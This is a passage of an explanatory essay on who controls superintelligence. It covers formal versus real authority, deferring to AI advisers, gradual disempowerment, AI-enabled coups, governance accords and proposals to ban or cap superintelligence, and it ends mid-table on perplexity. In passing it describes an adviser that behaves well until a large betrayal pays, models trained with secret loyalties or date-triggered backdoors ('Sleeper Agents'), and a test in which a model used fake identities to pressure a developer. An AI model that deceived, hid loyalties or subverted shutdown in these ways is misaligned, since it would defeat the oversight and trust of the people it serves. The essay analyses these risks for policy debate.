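People often have some of these without the others. The British monarch has the legal right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has used it since 1708. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding it. Someone who knows nothing about phones can buy one and return it within the month. A skydiver may understand the jump and be free to refuse it, but cannot reverse it after leaving the plane.

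A perfectly aligned superintelligence would not take away anyone's legal rights unless people wanted it to. It would also stop when told to, as long as its developers had intended that. So OpenAI's claim looks too strong if control only means being able to refuse.

The claim is much more plausible when applied to understanding. Suppose the machine proposes to redesign a country's power grid and banking system together, for reasons that would take an expert two hundred years to read. The government can say no, but it has no good way to tell whether it should. If it says yes, it may not be able to reverse the decision. After ten years, there might be nobody who remembers how to run the old system or can run the new one without the machine.

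An aligned machine would presumably explain its plan, and ministers already rely on summaries. But a summary leaves out nearly everything, and the machine would have to choose what to keep. Two honest summaries of the same plan could lead the same minister to opposite decisions. If the machine could predict how the minister would react to each, it would in effect be making the decision when it chose which one to give.

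People might also stay in charge by setting goals and leaving the methods to the machine, as a passenger gives a taxi driver an address. This works if the passenger cares mainly about the destination and will recognize it on arrival. But a country's goals conflict with each other, often in ways that appear only in the details of a plan. A government might ask for cheaper electricity and safer banks without realizing that it would have to choose between them.

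### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny. Similarly, a country's president has real control over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

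In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, and does so when she knows enough to choose for herself. When she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly might turn out much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, her expected profit is

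E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

B is the profit from the project that suits her best, E is the chance that she learns enough to identify it, and e is the chance that the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal. The last term, α, measures how well their interests match. In the simplest version, it is the probability that they prefer the same project.

Suppose the boss has time to investigate one decision in ten, the subordinate is informed about nine in ten, and α is 0.8. The boss gets 10 percent of the best possible profit from her own choices and about 65 percent from approving the subordinate's. The subordinate's choice prevails in 81 percent of decisions, even though the boss has the right to overrule every one.

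Aghion and Tirole list conditions that move real authority to the subordinate, including a boss with too much to supervise, urgent decisions, and several bosses who must agree before they can intervene. All of these would probably be worse with a superintelligence, which might make thousands of proposals a day and need answers to some within seconds.

Giving up real authority has a benefit in their model, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect the boss to overrule them. That benefit may be smaller with AI, since developers can train a system to work just as hard on proposals that people might reject.

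The boss in the model approves proposals she has not checked even when α is very low. With α at 0.1, she still does better than if she refused them. But this is safe only because the model assumes the subordinate's favorite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, which people could not assume about a misaligned superintelligence.

### An adviser who is usually right

Even with enough time, a person can have good reason to give up real authority. Suppose someone has to make many decisions, each between two options, one of which is better. An AI adviser picks the better option 95 percent of the time, and the person picks it 70 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong.

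| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 66.5% | 3.5% |
| **Person wrong** | 28.5% | 1.5% |

The person and the adviser disagree in 32 percent of cases (28.5 + 3.5). The adviser is right in 28.5 of those 32, or about 89 percent. So if the person has no other information, they do best by deferring every time. If they overruled the adviser in one disagreement out of ten to stay in practice, their score would fall from 95 percent to 92.5 percent.

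The person still has the legal right to decide, and can refuse or perhaps reverse any choice. But a sensible person never uses these powers, because overruling the adviser would make them worse off. The outcome is therefore the same as if the adviser had the right to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person has kept formal authority and voluntarily given up real authority.

The person's disagreement is still a useful warning that the adviser may be wrong. The adviser is right about 98 percent of the time when the person agrees with it, and 89 percent when the person disagrees. The person could therefore ask for a second opinion after each disagreement. But if only another AI is good enough to give one, that AI will be making the decision.

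The person knows better than the adviser on some questions. Someone choosing between two towns to live in might be 98 percent sure which they would enjoy more. If the adviser is still right 95 percent of the time, the person will be right in about 72 percent of their disagreements on such questions. Present AI systems also sometimes fail at things people find easy, and a person who knows where they fail can do better than by always deferring.

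The calculation changes if the adviser's aims are in doubt. Suppose it works against the person in a fraction q of decisions, picking the worse option as reliably as it would otherwise pick the better one. It then picks the better option with probability 0.95 − 0.9q. Always deferring would still beat deciding alone (70 percent) until q reached about 28 percent.

That result assumes that the adviser betrays the person at random and all the decisions matter equally. But MIRI warns that a misaligned adviser might behave well until a betrayal was worth the risk. For example, a person might face 999 decisions worth one point each and a last one worth 1,000, on which the adviser will deliberately mislead them. On average, deferring gains the person about 250 points on the small decisions but loses 700 on the large one, which they would have had a 70 percent chance of getting right on their own.

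Someone who doubts an adviser's aims should make the large and irreversible decisions themselves and delegate the rest. But recognizing which decisions are large takes some of the understanding they may have lost.

### Gradual disempowerment

When millions of people and organizations defer to machines, each for good reasons, the effects add up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI seeking power.

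Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. They think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. A city-dweller can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and has money to spend because somebody wants their work too. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, people can no longer rely on wages to buy what they need.

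Companies that check every AI decision lose business to companies that don't. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that machines will soon have, so fewer of them could take the work back. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits while their share of economic power shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

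Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. That need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, and their governments tend to be less responsive to citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become similarly unresponsive. Human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but its automated police would not. Elections could continue, but AI systems would draft and interpret laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow.

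**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume most of what circulates, a belief system could survive even if it benefited nobody. Human culture might also flourish but still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little power in the states around them.

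These systems may not correct each other. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect outright limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the more people gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

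### Would it really happen?

The argument relies on incentives and historical comparisons, and it does not measure how far the process has gone. Critics dispute several of its steps.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. The likely result is extreme inequality among people rather than everyone being disempowered. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay therefore guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

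This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it would not comfort people who own little. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and a formal position can outlast the power that came with it. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has little say in how it spends them. But British monarchs lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, so they are not a good example of a quiet decline.

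The same essay argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it much better once it has begun. That seems right for the early stages. Later, people may have less bargaining power because they have fewer skills, hold fewer jobs and pay less in taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out conflict. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, as though people wouldn't fight back as their position declined. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Countries also regulate technology and protect workers differently, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe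 a global loss.

Resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to be able to predict and suppress unrest. But police forces still need people, which suggests that resistance would be most effective early.

People also disagree about whether better alignment would solve the problem. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is exactly what is needed. But David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user, according to a summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin.

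Both could be partly right. Corrigible AI would let people change course if they agreed to. But if an aligned AI warned a company against automating its last human jobs, the company might automate them anyway because its competitors were doing so, and the AI might not be able to stop the race.

### Should people stay in charge?

Most of this discussion assumes that people should keep control. The proposals below range from keeping people in authority forever to letting machines act on their behalf without asking them.

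OpenAI says its core belief is that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must remain in control of the future. It would relax its proposed limits on superintelligence as safety methods and human abilities improve.

One argument for keeping people in charge is that developers can never be certain they have aligned a machine correctly, and people who keep control can fix a mistake they discover later. Another is that people value running their own lives. Many would refuse to let even a perfect adviser choose their spouse, and they wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

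The main argument against it is the harm done by human mistakes. In the example above, a person who insisted on deciding alone would be wrong six times as often as the adviser. If the decisions were medical, some patients would die from those errors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares leaving decisions to humans in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The argument is good if people know the AI is aligned, but nobody can yet establish that for a superintelligence.

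Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" in the same post in which he said superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams reported. He wants technology that gives all humans more agency, and thinks the whole industry will have to depart from its "default path" to achieve this.

Wang is right that a handover would be a choice and that people can reject it, but Will Fithian complained that Wang gave no hint of the alternative he had in mind. The point at which ordinary delegation becomes a handover is also hard to identify. Letting an AI book a flight or draft a budget doesn't hand over society, yet gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of such steps. The test for disempowerment, whether people can still take the work back, would help here too, but some people would have to stay in practice to keep that ability. Meta's plan would give everybody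 a machine to command, but a person who always followed the machine's advice would have no more real authority than the person in the example.

**Machines that care for people.** Geoffrey Hinton thinks humans will not be able to control a superintelligence by force because it will have a strong desire to survive and gain more control, Fortune reported. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

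At a later talk in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said developers should make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves". He expects that only caring AIs will be able to protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

The proposal has the advantage of not requiring people to outwit a superintelligence, and it might also be stable. Futurism quotes Hinton's argument that most such AIs would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals. Unfortunately, an AI that had acquired a slightly wrong version of the instinct would have the same reason to keep it.

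The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are bound up with chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reports. A machine might not need hormones to act caringly, just as a plane doesn't need feathers to fly. But his objection shows that the word "instinct" makes the task sound easier than it is, since nobody knows how to train a system to care about people and confirm that it worked.

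Hinton describes the mother as controlled by her baby, but a baby can't dismiss a parent who neglects it, and no court would have power over a superintelligent parent. Parents also usually raise children to manage without them. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, the AI should want people to realize "their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that the people in his analogy never become independent.

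**What people would want if they knew more.** In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine with this information would hand over box B.

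In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most subjects, so people should defer to it where they can, including on how to work out what they really want. This extends the deference example from facts to values. Deferring would also avoid fixing the moral views of one period forever. If people in ancient Athens had given a machine their values, it might still be enforcing slavery.

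The diamond is an easy case because the person can open the box. If a machine tells people that they would welcome a great change if they were wiser, they cannot check the claim, because they are not yet the wiser people whose opinion counts. An aligned machine and a manipulative one could say the same thing. Bostrom considers having people review a superintelligence's plans before it acts, but the reviewers would face the same difficulty as the minister with the summary.

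People might also want different things, however much they learned. Yudkowsky answered that the machine should act only where their wishes converge, and that blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. These rules would protect minorities, though they might leave the machine with little to do. He has since described the proposal as a goal for developers who are already confident that they can align a superintelligence, not as a plan for the first attempt.

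Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to consult the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, but its builders could just as easily have it consult only their own.

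## Which people would be in charge

It matters a great deal which people control a superintelligence, because "human control" could mean control by an elected assembly or by one person. If a superintelligence obeyed only its builders, it would be under human control, but most people might have no more say over its use than over a foreign army, and they could be worse off than if nobody had built it.

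### Why rulers and owners have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse orders or carry them out badly. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down. Martial law lasted about six hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

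Owners have depended on workers in a similar way. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Executives have to take such letters seriously as long as they need staff to build the models.

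This check is imperfect, because it gives power to people who are hard to replace rather than to the public. OpenAI's staff used it to overrule a board whose job was to restrain the company. Still, anyone who wanted to do something terrible on a large scale has had to persuade or frighten thousands of others into helping. Machines that could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would remove that obstacle, which could lead to gradual disempowerment or a sudden seizure of power.

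### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They think this could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three main risk factors:

- Loyalty to one person. A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left who might refuse an illegal order.
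- Secret loyalties. Somebody inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The model passes its security tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it later helps to carry out a coup.
- Exclusive access. A few people in a company or government have sole use of superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

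These factors can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it to hide a secret loyalty in the company's next model. A president could use the same model to find legal pretexts for dismissing officials who might object.

Some evidence suggests that a secret loyalty could survive ordinary safety work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But a fixed response to a date is much simpler than loyalty to a conspirator, which would have to guide a model through situations nobody had planned for.

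Armies made up mostly of machines are further off because armed forces take years to buy and test new equipment, an example of the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A plotter would also need a large lead in AI, because courts, legislatures and loyal army units could use AI to defend themselves. Someone who replaced every person who might refuse would have nobody left to help if the AI turned out to have aims of its own. That risk gives a plotter good reason to hesitate, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway.

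Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt rules against using their models to seize power, and enforce those rules against their own executives. They also want companies to check models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They think governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

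Buying from several suppliers is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, because governments already do it for other equipment. Building an AI that refuses unlawful orders may be the hardest. Human soldiers have the same duty, but a machine that can refuse its commander is harder to correct than one that always obeys. If developers make a mistake in teaching it the law, it might also refuse a lawful order to shut down. Developers would have to decide in advance which people could overrule it.

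### Four possible holders of control

A company, one government, an international body or many competing owners might control superintelligence. The table compares these possibilities, but its entries are judgments because nobody has ever controlled anything like it.

| Who holds control | Accountable to | Risk of abuse | Risk of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Directors, shareholders and the courts where it operates | High if a founder controls the board, though a government could intervene | High until one company wins |
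| One government | Voters, courts and a legislature in a democracy, but nobody abroad | High, because it already commands an army and police | High between rival states |
| An alliance or international body | Member governments, and voters only indirectly | Lower if members can block one another | Low among members, but outsiders might race to catch up |
| Many competing owners | Different people in each case | Lower for total domination, higher for misuse by any one owner | High, and it may never end |

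A company and a government can restrain each other, though not always for long. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. Desmarais reports that the government labeled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and that by the end of the month OpenAI had signed a deal with the Department of War. Anthropic could refuse because the government did not own it, but the refusal achieved less than it might have because the government could go to a competitor.

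An international body has the strongest claim to represent everyone, but it may be too slow or too divided to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material around the world but has no troops, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. Members would also need to stop the most powerful one from seizing the superintelligence. An alliance of democracies might agree more easily, but China would have strong reasons to compete with it.

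Many owners can keep each other in check only while none gets far ahead. Zuckerberg says rivals copy innovations within months, which suggests that leads are short. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal about 20 months of progress at today's pace. That could be enough to give one owner a decisive strategic advantage, and the others could then no longer keep that owner in check.

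### OpenAI's case for spreading power

OpenAI would rather have many holders of superintelligence than a few. According to Desmarais, Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. The company's principles describe two options, in which either people hold superintelligence "in a decentralised way" or a handful of companies use and control it. In its November statement, OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. It wants many companies to succeed, rather than a race that only one wins.

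There are good reasons to give many people access to capable AI. If one company's AI serves its owner at the customers' expense, the customers can switch to another, and citizens with capable AI of their own are harder to deceive or dominate. But access doesn't give people control. OpenAI decides what its models will refuse, who may have an account and when to retire a model that people rely on. If a billion people came to depend on one company's AI, wide access would increase that company's power. Publishing the models for anyone to download would spread control further, though only those with enough chips could run the largest.

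Wide access also spreads dangerous abilities. Suppose a billion people could use a model capable of designing a pandemic virus, and one in ten million wanted to make one. That would be 100 people, and a single success might be enough to start a pandemic. Everyone else could use the same model for defense, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months. Defenders have better chances in software, where a company that gets a new model early can use it to fix flaws in its code before attackers find them.

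Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in June. A limited release makes misuse less likely, but it is also a mild version of exclusive access, because it gives a few organizations abilities that everyone else lacks.

One compromise would be to give everybody the safer abilities and share the dangerous ones among institutions that can watch each other, including courts, legislatures and rival companies. That seems better than either extreme. Somebody would still have to choose the institutions, and at present it would mostly be the AI companies.

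### Who decides in late 2026

Company leaders decide what to train and when to release it. Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't overrule him. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect most of its directors. These boards can formally stop a project. But Altman's return in 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired him, showed that a board may have little real authority when staff and investors oppose its decision.

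Outside evaluators are a newer check. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge to admit them to Anthropic. They would verify that Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during and after training. The role Amodei describes does not include stopping a training run.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf, who studies political communication, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as Anthropic pays its engineers, they would depend on the company they were checking, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor,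 Arthur Andersen.

Karpf also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR, one of the organizations Amodei has in mind, is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These are serious weaknesses, but even an evaluator without authority can be useful if it is free to publish what it finds. That freedom may therefore matter more than working in the company's offices.

### The White House Accord and the bodies around it

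President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence Inc. were not among the signers. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into systems;
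- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, although Trump described it as morally binding, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore comply while their auditors checked quite different things. The signers acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

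Officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Because the companies hire the auditors, Karpf's objection about who pays the evaluators applies to the auditors too.

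The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the government examine some models itself. Developers who take part give it early access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft (GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*). The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Because participation is voluntary, the arrangement gives officials time to prepare for a dangerous model but no power to block its release.

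Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, and said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. Its chairs helped set the December deadlines, its most concrete result so far.

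The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which to prioritize, and advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors should notify the task force before filing charges if it asks them to, unless the matter is urgent (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). It targets foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. One of its co-chairs also wants to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, but the task force's mandate doesn't cover whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

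The government will depend on assurances from the companies that make advanced models until it can assess the models independently, according to an India Narrative report cited by IANS. Congress might demand more than assurances. In *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the companies, and some members of Congress have proposed binding laws.

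### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence and a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue would advance at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19 (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

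On the eve of the summit, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning could still be useful if it stopped one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for much the same reason. As Bessent described it, the AI channel would not limit what either side trains, just as the hotline did not limit how many weapons either side built.

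### The legitimacy objection

Even a wise and careful company might have no right to make this decision for everyone. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people" while saying they respect democracy. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. Karpf doesn't think the industry should design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

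In "The Politics of Superintelligence" (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes the people who build it look like the only ones qualified to manage it, and distracts from the power that AI already gives them. This fairly describes who gains from the idea of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. If superintelligence is possible, ignoring it would leave the same few people in charge.

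The companies could argue that inventors don't normally need the public's permission, and that elected governments have chosen not to stop them. That defense is reasonable for most inventions but weaker here, because the possible harm includes human extinction and would not stop at any border. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote for the government that regulates its AI companies. OpenAI says that how far superintelligence should exceed people is a question "that society must answer", but doesn't explain in that statement how society would do so.

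TVW reports that Yann LeCun considers centralized control the greater danger because he expects people to get all their information through AI. If he is right, giving one body a monopoly on superintelligence for the sake of safety would make matters worse.

People who fear a misaligned AI more than the people in charge of it have a reason to prefer fewer projects. If each project had a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of ten projects would lose control would be about 40 percent. With a single project, the risk would stay at 5 percent, but everyone would depend on the character of the people who ran it. Nobody has measured either danger well enough to say which is greater. Requiring every project to accept outside inspection would help with both, which may be why people who disagree about superintelligence often agree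 on inspection.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans don't want companies to pursue superintelligence the way they are now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building it, sponsored a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until they have proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

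The 64 percent combines people who say superintelligence should never be built with people who might welcome it as soon as it was proven safe. Few people would object to requiring proof of safety unless the question also included a drawback, such as a delay in curing diseases or China taking the lead.

An earlier poll asked about prevention more directly. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which also favors strict regulation, and 63 percent said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Most respondents had probably never had to think about the word before. Both sponsors wanted this kind of result, which is a reason to look closely at their questions but does not make the answers false.

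A Townhall column cites two more polls but gives no sponsor, sample or exact wording for either, so they deserve less weight. In one, 63 percent believed superintelligence could destroy humanity. In the other, from September 2026, a majority of respondents, including Trump voters, favored an immediate halt to its development. That is a stronger demand than proof of safety, and majority support for it might mean that the summer's incidents had hardened opinion, or only that the pollster had asked a different question.

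## Proposals to ban, cap or slow superintelligence

A majority that wants to halt superintelligence would still have to decide what to forbid, who should enforce the rule and when it should apply. Most proposals would ban superintelligence, cap how far its abilities may exceed people's, or slow its development.

### A ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

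The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban. Its first condition may be very hard to meet because AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk. Some of the evidence that could bring them to agree might have to come from systems close to the banned kind, which nobody could build during a ban. Supporters can reply that developers should not build a machine they cannot show to be safe. The second condition does not specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement.

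LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes that Parliament make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in Britain and that AISI become the regulator.

A much more detailed bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, defined broadly enough to cover AGI, and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

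A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors say these penalties are similar to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, though, an AI company could break the law by accident and not find out until it tested the finished model.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that could be too late if the argument about loss of control is right. The most important parts of the bill are therefore the pause and the review of plans, which take effect before training.

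Roll Call adds that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models might qualify. Mythos 5, for example, used fake identities to pressure a real software developer during a test. A court would have to decide how much deception brings a system under the ban.

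The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. The strongest objection is that an American ban would not stop anyone in China from building superintelligence.

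### A cap relative to people

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

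OpenAI wants shared standards so that a careful company does not fall behind a careless one, but it does not say who would enforce them. Sam Altman has suggested that discussing the standards could help carry out the White House Accord.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the idea further in the company's essay on perplexity. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and specify what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as building a successor to the tools that monitor models by reading their chain of thought. He does not propose a number for the limit.

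The strongest objection to capability thresholds is that nobody has a good way to measure how far a machine exceeds people. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for them.

### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose these were 80, 50 and 10 percent for a three-token passage. Multiplying them gives 0.04, the probability of the whole passage. The cube root of 0.04 is about 0.34, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or about 2.9, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

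Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.07 in this example. If L is the natural log of perplexity, the average probability for the correct token is e^(−L). The table applies this formula to Pachocki's figures, which come from testing OpenAI's models on the company's own code.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What appeared, or may appear |
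|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
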